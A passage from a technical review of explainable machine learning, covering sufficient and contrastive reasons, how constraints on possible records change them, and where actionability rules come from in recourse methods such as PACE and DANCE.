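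Filtering works better when a program can generate many varied candidates with little computation, as the rejection method of Sabu and colleagues does. Filtering also produces a list of rejected records, from which an auditor can see that a decision depends on a locked feature such as age.

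## Reasons for a decision when some records are impossible

A counterfactual shows how a decision could have gone the other way, but the person affected may also want to know which facts about them settled it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any value is left out.

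### Why this decision, and what could change it

Their example is a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three further conditions: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. The college admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons:

- He passed the exam and has applied before.
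- He passed the exam and has work experience.

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if only those features changed. These are the minimal flipping sets used in the responsibility score. Greg's admission has two: the exam alone, and the earlier application together with the work experience.

The two kinds of reason determine each other. If Greg had no work experience, the exam and the earlier application would still be enough to admit him. Any set of changes that leaves a sufficient reason unchanged cannot flip the decision. Conversely, if no change to a set of features can flip the decision, the remaining features determine it, so they must contain a sufficient reason. The contrastive reasons are therefore the smallest sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022)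 traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis. Greg's grades belong to no reason of either kind, which is consistent with the paper's further point that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one.

Changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason can flip the decision, but may not, because only some of the new values may work. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) therefore propose explanations that give both the new values and the features that must stay the same. In their example, a classifier gives the label 1 if the third of three yes/no features is 1, or if the first two both are. It gives the record (1, 0, 0) the label 0. Setting the third feature to 1 flips the label regardless of the other two, while setting the second to 1 works only as long as the first stays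 at 1. This difference matters to an applicant whose other circumstances may change before she reapplies.

### Leaving out impossible records

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values of the other features. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a common criticism is that this makes reasons too large or uninformative. One response from researchers is to require a reason to hold only with high probability, and another is to require it to hold only for records that can exist.

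Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, take the second route. They imagine a company whose classifier shortlists computer science graduates according to which of four courses they took. It accepts three combinations:

- Logic and Knowledge Representation
- Probability and Knowledge Representation
- Probability and Artificial Intelligence, without Logic

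The university requires every student to take Probability or Logic. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. Only nine of the 16 combinations of these four courses satisfy these rules.

Suppose a shortlisted student took only Probability and Artificial Intelligence. Without the rules, the only sufficient reason for shortlisting her is that she took both courses and did not take Logic. The rules make Probability redundant in that reason, because everyone who took Artificial Intelligence also took Probability.

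The rules also change the contrastive reasons. Without them, a change to any one of the three courses would lose her the interview. But if she had skipped Probability and changed nothing else, she would have taken Artificial Intelligence without its prerequisite, which the rules don't allow. The two remaining contrastive reasons are taking Logic and not taking Artificial Intelligence.

To compute these reasons, Gorji and Rubin give every impossible record the same label as the decision they are explaining, so that none of them can count as a counterexample. Having the classifier reject impossible students, which may seem more natural, makes the reasons longer. The table shows the result for a student who took only Logic and Knowledge Representation.

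| Label given to impossible records | Sufficient reason for shortlisting her |
|---|---|
| Whatever the classifier gives them | Took Logic and Knowledge Representation |
| Shortlist | Took Knowledge Representation |
| Refuse | Took Logic and Knowledge Representation, but not Artificial Intelligence |

The last reason mentions Artificial Intelligence only to exclude some students who took it without taking Probability, and those students cannot exist.

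Rules about which records are possible never require adding conditions to a reason. A reason that holds for all records also holds for the possible ones, though some of its conditions may become unnecessary. The number of reasons can increase, however. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to tell whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. For one board, the answer had eight sufficient reasons. A rule that no square holds both symbols raised the number to 11, and adding the rules about whose turn it is raised it to 46.

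### Learning the rules and reporting them

Gorji and Rubin wrote their rules by hand. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learn them from the data:

1. Remove the column that holds the decisions.
2. Choose a feature value, such as "married", and treat it as a label to predict from the other features.
3. Have a solver list the if-then rules that predict it without exception in the data and contain no unnecessary condition.
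4. Repeat this for the other values and features, skipping any rule that restates an earlier one. For example, "married men are husbands" means the same as "men who are not husbands are not married".

They tried this on 24 datasets, most of them in several versions with numbers grouped into different bands. The program found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, with each rule limited to five feature values. The average rule held more than 99 per cent of the time on records not used to find the rules.

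Even if each rule rarely fails, the failures can add up. If a dataset has 2,000 rules and each fails for 1 per cent of new records, the average new record breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records, but the program would then treat those records as impossible even though they describe real people.

One of the paper's examples shows how learned rules affect an explanation. A classifier predicts a low income for men who are neither married nor husbands, and a high income for everyone else. The record to explain is a separated man whose relationship is listed as "not in family". Suppose the rules are that husbands are married and that men listed as "not in family" are separated.

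| | Without rules | With both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | Marital status, relationship and sex together | Relationship and sex; or marital status and sex |
| Contrastive reasons | Marital status; or relationship; or sex | Sex; or marital status and relationship together |

With the rules in force, changing his status to "married" is not enough, because he would be a married man listed as "not in family". Changing his relationship to "husband" is not enough either, because he would be a separated husband. Both entries have to change at once. (Yu and colleagues give this pair using only the rule about men outside a family. Under that rule alone, changing the relationship would be enough.)

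Yu and colleagues prove that every contrastive reason found under the rules contains one that exists without them. This is because a change that reaches a possible record with another label also counts when there are no rules. Adding rules may also make some contrastive reasons disappear entirely. Suppose a classifier checks whether the number of 1s among three features is odd. Changing the first feature alone flips the label. But if a rule keeps the first two features equal, they always change together and their effects cancel out, so the label depends only on the third feature.

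The experiments agree with the theory. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest reason for predictions by binarized neural networks, a simplified kind of network that solvers can analyse.

| Dataset | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
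| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Recidivism | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Many single-feature changes that appear to flip a decision produce records that break a rule. A large part of an ordinary sufficient reason may therefore be there only to exclude impossible records.

The shorter reasons depend on the rules being true, and the rule about men outside a family is false, since many of them are divorced or have never married. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules each explanation used. Their program first checks whether the reason holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program tests the rules one at a time and removes each one the reason doesn't need. For the reason "relationship and sex", only the rule about men outside a family would be left. A reader who knows a divorced man living alone could then reject the explanation. If either of two rules would be enough,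 the program reports only one, depending on the order in which it checks them.

Rules also affect how other explanation tools score. Yu and colleagues checked whether the features picked out by SHAP, LIME and Anchor settled the decision. Anchor looks for feature values that nearly always produce the same label. For classifiers that are lists of if-then rules, SHAP's explanations passed 49 per cent of the time when every record counted as possible and 92 per cent when the learned rules applied. The rates rose from 6 to 31 per cent for LIME and from 24 to 74 per cent for Anchor. If the learned rules are right, many of the original failures depended on counterexamples that cannot occur. Most of the explanations that passed still contained unnecessary features.

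### "Pregnant" and "woman"

Excluding impossible records can also leave, or even create, uninformative reasons. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example of a classifier that labels anyone who is a woman or pregnant 1. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both sufficient reasons, and neither contains the other. But under the constraint that only women can be pregnant, "pregnant" adds nothing to "woman".

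Another of their examples, with the same two features, shows a worse problem. It amounts to a classifier that ignores sex and approves everyone who is not pregnant. For a man, "not pregnant" is a sufficient reason for approval. Once the rule excludes pregnant men, "man" is also a sufficient reason, because every possible man is approved. Someone checking this classifier for discrimination could wrongly conclude from that second reason that it uses the applicant's sex.

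Accounting for constraints can greatly increase the number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a university gives a prize to every student with honours, and a student has honours exactly if she passed at least five of ten modules. The prize classifier uses only the honours column. One student passed all ten modules and so has honours. If we ignore the link between modules and honours, her prize has a single sufficient reason, which is honours. If we include it, any five of her passes guarantee honours and therefore the prize, so each of the 252 possible sets of five passes is also a sufficient reason.

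Cooper and Amgoud state the general case with $n$ yes/no features. The classifier reads only the last one, which is 1 exactly when at least $k = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are. If every feature is 1, the number of sufficient reasons is

$$\binom{n-1}{k} + 1.$$

The paper prints $\binom{n}{k}$ for the first term, but the sets can draw only on the $n-1$ other features. In the example, $n$ is 11 and $k$ is 5. With 21 features there would be 184,757 reasons.

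Cooper and Amgoud's remedy uses the coverage of a reason, which is the set of possible records that match it. They discard a reason if another one covers all the same records and more. "Woman" covers all women and "pregnant" covers only some, so the method discards "pregnant". Of the 1,024 possible students, 638 have honours, but only 32 passed any particular set of five modules. All 32 also have honours, so the method discards the 252 sets and keeps honours. If two reasons cover exactly the same records, the strictest version of the method keeps just one.

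The broader reason is not always the better one to give. In a test on patients with head injuries, Gorji and Rubin found two sufficient reasons for one prediction. One has three conditions, including the patient's age group. The other replaces that age group with two conditions that rule out two other age groups, so it is longer but covers more patients. They kept both, because preferring one would require deciding whether brevity or breadth matters more. Choosing by coverage means favouring breadth.

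Discarding reasons also breaks the duality. To lose the prize, the student would have to lose honours and fail six modules, and deriving this takes the complete list of 253 reasons. If honours is the only reason listed, the duality suggests that losing honours would be enough, but nobody with ten passes can lack honours. Someone working out what to change therefore needs the complete list, although the short one suits someone who wants to understand what the classifier uses.

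Finding the broadest reasons is also harder. An ordinary sufficient reason can be refuted with one possible record that matches it and has a different label. To show that a reason is not among the broadest, someone has to find a broader one and prove that it is sufficient, which is itself a hard problem. Earlier work showed that testing whether a set of feature values, possibly including unnecessary ones, fixes the decision is co-NP-complete. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether such a set is one of the broadest reasons is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which most computer scientists believe is a harder class. With $n$ features, finding a broadest reason takes at most $n$ such tests.

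A faster version checks reasons only against a sample of records. For $m$ records and $n$ features, its running time is at worst proportional to $m^2n^2$, and the classifier can be a black box. But the reasons may contradict each other. Suppose a program's reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young milk, and its reason for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. Both reasons hold in a sample without a platypus, but a platypus does both, so the reasons would make it both a mammal and a non-mammal.

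### True reasons that lead to another refusal

The duality also predicts when a true explanation will fail the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests this prediction on explanations that language models write after a rule system refuses a request.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than the permitted 100,000 dollars in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from admission. The model Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home. The two sufficient reasons have no feature in common, so the family has to address both.

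The duality implies that changing only the features in one reason can reverse a refusal only if that reason shares a feature with every other reason. Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into small programs. Four control access to software systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. The programs are small enough to test on every combination of feature values. In six of the seven, for at least 95 per cent of refusals with several reasons, fixing any single reason would not have been enough. In the seventh, the reasons share a feature for the person's role, so fixing any one of them can work.

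In these figures, the person's request stays fixed. One of the access systems refuses new requests to run software with special privileges but exempts updates to software that is already running. Changing the request to an update would reverse every such refusal, but it would then be a different request. Once the test rules out this change, no single reason is enough in any refusal that has several. This restriction makes the contrastive reasons longer, as the learned rules of Yu and colleagues do.

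Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. An explanation passes if some change to the features it cites would get the same request approved. The table shows how often explanations passed when the prompt asked for two to four sentences.

| Reasons for the refusal | Features that have to change, on average | 11 small open models | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 89% | 100% |
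| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation is correct does not catch these failures. In the study, a check's score is how often it ranks a passing explanation above a failing one, so 0.5 is chance. For the small models, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on those with several. When there were several reasons, failing explanations were about as likely as passing ones to give a true reason.

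Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. Three of them scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when asked whether the stated reasons were true. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67 when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly what the explanation named. A lender or agency that uses a model to check its letters should therefore ask whether the request would succeed after those changes, and should first test the model on cases where a program can compute the answer.

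The prompt also affects how often explanations pass. In a test on three small models, asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three small models that received a computed list of all the reasons passed 95 per cent of the time on average. An agency that runs the rules itself can compute that list.

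The pass rates are based on a lenient test. An explanation passes if any change to the cited features would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V asked the three small models what to change and applied exactly what they proposed. The system then approved the request for only 17 to 21 per cent of explanations, although 25 to 34 per cent had passed.

Limiting the number of reasons can cause the same failure in credit letters. The official interpretation of Regulation B advises American lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If each of five reasons is enough to deny a loan, an applicant who is told only four and fixes them all will still be denied.

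Listing every reason does not help if one of them rests on something the person cannot change. Arunkumar V also held such features fixed, including citizenship for food assistance and student aid, and a lifetime entry on the sex-offender register for public housing. With these features fixed, 45 per cent of food assistance refusals with several reasons allowed no recourse, as did 70 per cent of those for student aid and 86 per cent of those for public housing. These refusals are fixed predictions, like those Kothari and colleagues found in credit data.

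The study counts every combination of feature values equally, however rare, so the shares are not estimates for real applicants. For public housing, it holds three features fixed. If three permanent bars each applied in half of all combinations, at least one would apply in seven-eighths of them, so a figure near 86 per cent is unsurprising. Far fewer than half of real applicants are on the sex-offender register. The study did not measure whether the models' output for people in this position includes a statement that no change will help.

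## Where the rules come from and how they go wrong

A solver can prove that a loan applicant has no recourse, but the proof is only as reliable as the rules it uses. If a rule is too strict and treats her bank balance as fixed, the solver will conclude that she has no way to get the loan, even if saving another 5,000 would be enough. If a rule is too loose, the solver may recommend an impossible change, such as becoming two years younger. Which error is more likely depends largely on where the rule came from.

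### Data dictionaries

The easiest source of rules to use is a dataset's documentation, or data dictionary, which gives the meaning, units and codes of each column. Kothari and colleagues use it for what they call inherent constraints, which hold for everyone, such as physical limits and the rule that a person has exactly one marital status. Such rules are seldom too strict, but a set taken from a data dictionary alone is usually too loose because the dictionary contains little information about people's lives.

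When a dataset is poorly documented, researchers have to guess which features can change. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* uses an Australian credit dataset whose columns are labelled only A1 to A14. The researchers let all of them change freely, though any of them could be the applicant's age. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they fix only sex, although the usual version also records age and earlier offences. In a dataset on school results, they let parents' education rise, which a student can hardly bring about. They make the opposite error with a diabetes dataset, where they fix the number of pregnancies even though it can rise.

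### Rules written by hand

PACE, the answer-set program of Iakovets and colleagues, is a good case for studying hand-written rules because the paper prints all of them. It uses five features from the Adult census data and a small neural network that predicts, with 82 per cent accuracy, whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The rules are:

- Age and sex stay the same.
- Education can move one level up or down.
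- Occupation can change only to one that the rules list as a neighbour of the current one.
- Weekly hours can rise or fall by 5 or 10, and must stay between 1 and 80.

The researchers ran PACE and five other methods on 1,000 people's records. They used the original software for DiCE and their own simplified versions of the rest. Two of these, VCNet and C-CHVAE, learn to generate records that resemble the data.

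| Method | Changed the prediction | Obeyed the rules | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| C-CHVAE (simplified) | 53.1% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| VCNet (simplified) | 32.5% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Wachter and colleagues (simplified) | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The first column gives the share of people for whom the method found a counterfactual, and the second gives the share of its counterfactuals that satisfied the rules. If the rules are right, multiplying the two gives roughly the share of people who got a counterfactual they could use. PACE does best on this measure, although it finds no counterfactual for three in four people.

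### Why PACE always obeys

PACE generates only records that obey its rules, and the compliance score checks those records against the same rules, so the score would be 100 per cent even if the rules were absurd. Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this "by construction", and they ran a second test to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the search.

In this test, each method could change up to two features for each of 200 people. A random search that followed the same rules as PACE, with 500 candidates per person, found a counterfactual for 29.5 per cent of people. PACE found one for the same share, with the same average number of changes, but took about 50 per cent longer. Another random search generated candidates without using the rules, then discarded any that broke them. This left 10.8 per cent of its candidates, or about 54 per person, and it found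 a counterfactual for 22.0 per cent of people.

The printed rules give a person at most five choices of hours, three of education and four of occupation, which makes 60 combinations. Five hundred random draws will try practically all of them, which explains the tie. PACE's lead over DiCE in compliance therefore comes from the rules, and almost any search that applied them could match it. A complete search cannot miss a feasible record, though, and this advantage matters more as the number of feasible records grows.

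Iakovets and colleagues showed this by letting people move several steps at once instead of one. The random search in this comparison had only 80 candidates per person.

| Steps allowed | Average number of feasible records | Complete search succeeded | Random search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 185 | 41.3% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 330 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 503 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
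| 5 | 703 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 925 | 82.7% | 76.0% |

(The average of 57 is hard to reconcile with the printed rules, which allow at most 45 records for anyone outside craft and repair work.)

The success rate rose from 24.0 to 82.7 per cent, while compliance stayed at 100 per cent because each search obeyed the rules then in force. With six steps, a high-school graduate can acquire a professional degree without any increase in age. Both success rates depend on how far the researchers let people move, so neither is an estimate of how many people have recourse.

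### Errors in the printed rules

Even the strictest version is too loose in places. It lets education go down as well as up, so a master's degree can become a bachelor's. Other researchers routinely forbid this. *ElliCE*, for example, lists non-decreasing education as a typical constraint, and Sabu and colleagues enforce such one-way rules exactly.

PACE also holds age fixed while education rises, so a person can gain a master's degree without getting any older. If PACE adopted the two rules common elsewhere, that education never falls and that it rises only if age does, education could not change at all. Anyone whose only counterfactuals involve a different education would then have none.

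A lower degree can still help someone understand the classifier, but Iakovets and colleagues present their counterfactuals as feasible interventions.

Other rules are too strict. Someone who left college early cannot go straight to a bachelor's degree, because the rules put two kinds of associate degree in between. Someone with a master's has to attend a professional school before getting a doctorate. A salesperson can become a manager only after working as a clerk, or after working in technical support and then in a profession.

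The occupations also form four groups with no moves between them: office and professional work, manual trades, services, and protective or military work. A mechanic can become a farmer but never a salesperson, and a cleaner can never become a driver. Allowing more steps doesn't help, because no path connects the groups. All the managerial and professional jobs are in the first group, so the rules exclude them for everyone in the other three.

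### DANCE and its benchmark

PACE relies entirely on hand-written rules. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, present DANCE, which can also learn from data how features depend on each other. It represents these dependencies as a graph, with a weighted arrow from each feature to those it helps predict. An expert can supply all or part of the graph, and DANCE uses the expert's version wherever it conflicts with the data.

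DANCE then predicts each feature of a candidate record from the features that point to it, and penalises the gap:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(x'_i - \sum_{p} w_{p \to i}\, x'_p\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $w_{p \to i}$ is the weight on the arrow from feature $p$ to feature $i$. For nonlinear dependencies, DANCE can instead use probability tables, in which a pregnant man, for example, has a probability of zero. The search also uses penalties like DiCE's for the label, distance and variety, and another for the number of features changed. It can enforce fixed features and permitted ranges as hard limits.

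Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 public datasets, using graphs learned from the data. DANCE had the best average rank on six of seven measures, all except diversity. Its average rank for plausibility was 2.54, compared with 4.33 for DiCE. Without the dependency penalty, plausibility was about 20 per cent worse, but the counterfactuals were more varied and changed fewer features, and the same share flipped the label.

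The plausibility measure is circular, like PACE's compliance score, because it is the same penalty that DANCE minimises. Another method, LUX, returns only real records from the data, which are possible by definition, yet its average plausibility rank was 3.55, behind DANCE's artificial records. Real people deviate from any formula, as the loan applicant with an extra 2,500 in savings did, and the measure penalises every deviation. Bobek and colleagues caution that errors in the learned graph can make the constraints too permissive or too restrictive, and they recommend expert review when the stakes are high.

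People can judge an explanation independently of the program's rules. Because new surveys are expensive, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) trained a language model to imitate the ratings of 206 people, including their ratings of feasibility. Models without this training may not be good substitutes for people. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) found that the judgements of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model differed significantly from people's on satisfaction, completeness and usefulness.

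### The email trial

Bobek and colleagues also tried DANCE with FreshMail, an email-marketing company in Kraków where Bałec works. They trained a classifier on a sample of 100,000 campaigns to separate bad ones from acceptable ones, based on how often recipients opened the emails, clicked, complained or unsubscribed. Marketing experts drew the dependency graph, which reflects, for instance, their view that the best sending time differs between business and consumer audiences. The search could change the sending time and the style of the subject line but not the topic or layout.

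DANCE found a change that flipped the label for 3,248 (65 per cent) of 5,000 campaigns that the classifier had labelled bad. Most proposals changed a single feature, usually the sending hour. For one cosmetics campaign, the proposal was to remove the percentages and emojis from the subject line and send the email at eight in the morning instead of eleven.

The trial shows that experts can express their knowledge in a form the search can use, and that the resulting proposals are small enough for marketers to try. Whether the proposals raise open rates remains unclear, because success meant only that the classifier changed its prediction, and the classifier is wrong about a third of the time. Bobek and colleagues report no comparison of open rates with and without the changes. If careful marketers tend to send at eight, moving a careless campaign to eight could change the prediction without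 getting more people to open the email. FreshMail could test the proposals by sending the original email to a random half of a mailing list and the altered version to the other half.

The researchers also found that the proposed sending hours differed between business and consumer campaigns, which they take as a sign that the constraints worked. But the hours may have differed before DANCE changed anything.

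### Rules mined from data

A program that mines rules from data treats anything that never occurs in the data as impossible, so its rules tend to be too strict. This is how Asael and colleagues got the housing rule that excludes ordinary flats, and how Yu and colleagues got the false rule that men outside a family are separated. Causal constraints inferred from data can also have the wrong direction.

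Some mined rules reflect real constraints. In the tax data of Asael and colleagues, people in the same state who give the same answer about whether they have children also have the same child exemption, because the law sets it. But a mining algorithm checks only whether the pattern has exceptions, and many coincidental patterns have none either.

Real data contain errors, so a rule-mining program that accepts no exceptions can discard a true rule because of one typing mistake. A program that tolerates exceptions avoids this, but it can also keep rules that have real exceptions. Zhao and colleagues, whose program produces artificial records, keep a rule if at most 0.5 per cent of the rows it applies to break it. In a table of 30,000 people, their program could keep a rule about everyone even if 150 of them broke it, and would then impose that rule on every artificial record.

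### Rules drafted by language models

Zhao and colleagues supplement mining with a language model. They give the model a description of the dataset, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows, and have it write candidate rules as code. Another program tests each rule on the whole table and returns up to 20 rows that break it. The model then has three attempts to revise the rule. In tests on three kinds of rule with two language models, this process detected violations better than a single prompt in all 18 comparisons.

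Language models can also propose rules without seeing any records. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), the model gets only the column names and descriptions, and a program then checks its proposals against the training data. Withholding the records from the model protects people's data, and the check catches some false rules, but a false rule that happens to hold in the training data will pass.

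As another safeguard, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) asks a model five times which features can and cannot affect each other, and keeps only the answers that appear every time. The remaining constraints are more reliable, but there are fewer of them, so they rule out less. Giving the model descriptions of the features helped when the feature names were cryptic, such as single letters, but sometimes misled it when the names were already clear.

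These three tests concern artificial data and causal graphs. Their checks do not work for actionability constraints, because a table with one record per person does not show how people change over time. A language model may well state correctly that nobody can lose a doctorate, but someone else has to confirm it. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) avoids this problem by using language models only for the search and relying on the user to supply the constraints.

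### What "changeable" assumes about a person's life

A rule that income can rise holds for the feature in general but may be false for a particular applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such rules rest on assumptions about people's lives that a lender is in no position to make.

They first argue that people change features only by doing something, and that different actions can produce the same change. An applicant who needs a higher income could find a better-paid job or wait for a raise. If the lender also considers how long she has been in her job, changing jobs resets that feature to zero and may get her refused again. Waiting increases both features, so a smaller raise may be enough. A consequence rule can describe either action, but the right rule depends on which one she chooses,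 and her record doesn't include that choice.

The effort a change requires depends just as much on the person. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with 5,000 dollars of income and another's with 10,000, but neither figure measures how hard those changes would be for the applicant. Advice to stay in her job could also conflict with her other goals, such as changing jobs for better health insurance.

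A lender could tailor its advice to a loan applicant if it knew about her health, family and plans. But to respect her choices in this way, it would have to intrude on her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Choosing what to recommend also gives the lender power it can use for its own benefit. For example, it could tell her which changes would get her a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender, without mentioning that other changes would get her a cheaper loan.

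This argument applies to features that a rule treats as changeable because some people can change them. It does not show that all actionability constraints are arbitrary. A rule that age cannot decrease, for example, holds for everyone.

### Asking the person

The obvious way to find out what people can change is to ask them, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes doing so before the search starts. People mark the features they cannot change, which become hard constraints. They can then rank the others by difficulty or give each a score, which the search treats as preferences. A lender would learn much less from these answers than from collecting data about an applicant's family or health, but it might still use them against the applicant, for example if she says she cannot raise her income.

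The researchers had no real answers, so they simulated them on partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features. An exact solver had to find a change that led to approval and left the record at least as typical of the data as before. A faster method, based on neural networks, favoured typical records but did not require them.

| Features each person could change | Exact solver succeeded | Fast method succeeded | Fast method's records at least as typical |
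|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Rules that apply to everyone can make recourse look far more common than it is. But part of the exact solver's decline comes from requiring records to be typical.

Rankings are less restrictive because they remove no options, so the exact solver still succeeded for 95.9 per cent of people. But for 39 to 49 per cent of people, depending on how heavily the ranking was weighted, the advice included a change to the feature they had ranked hardest. That advice was useless to anyone who meant "impossible" by "hardest", so the questions have to distinguish the two.

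In another simulation, race affected only which features a person could change. White applicants could mostly change their income and savings, while the others could mostly change the size and length of the loan. This alone produced gaps between the groups in how much people had to change. The gaps are a product of the simulation, but an audit that gave everyone the same rules would have missed them.

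Barocas and colleagues doubt that people, when asked, can list every circumstance that matters. A varied menu of counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, lets them choose without explaining themselves. But with enough answers from the lender's model, someone could reconstruct it, and lenders want to keep it secret. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. They would also require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they call for studies that follow refused applicants to see which actions worked.

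### Acting only on rules that everyone accepts

An auditor usually cannot ask each applicant. When the parties disagree about the rules, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only the constraints they all accept. Extra constraints can only remove records from a reachable set, so if someone has no recourse under the agreed rules, adding the disputed ones would not change that finding.

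Kothari and colleagues say that an audit using only the agreed rules can show that a model does harm but cannot certify that it is safe, because the applicant may be unable to reach an approved record that those rules allow. With PACE's rules, the parties might agree that age and sex stay fixed but disagree about moves between occupations. The auditor would then let a mechanic move into any occupation. If the classifier still predicted a low income for every record the rules allowed, the finding that he could not get a high-income prediction would stand however the disagreement was settled. If it predicted a high income once he became a manager, the auditor would have to leave his case open, and a careers adviser would need to ask him whether he could make the move before recommending it.
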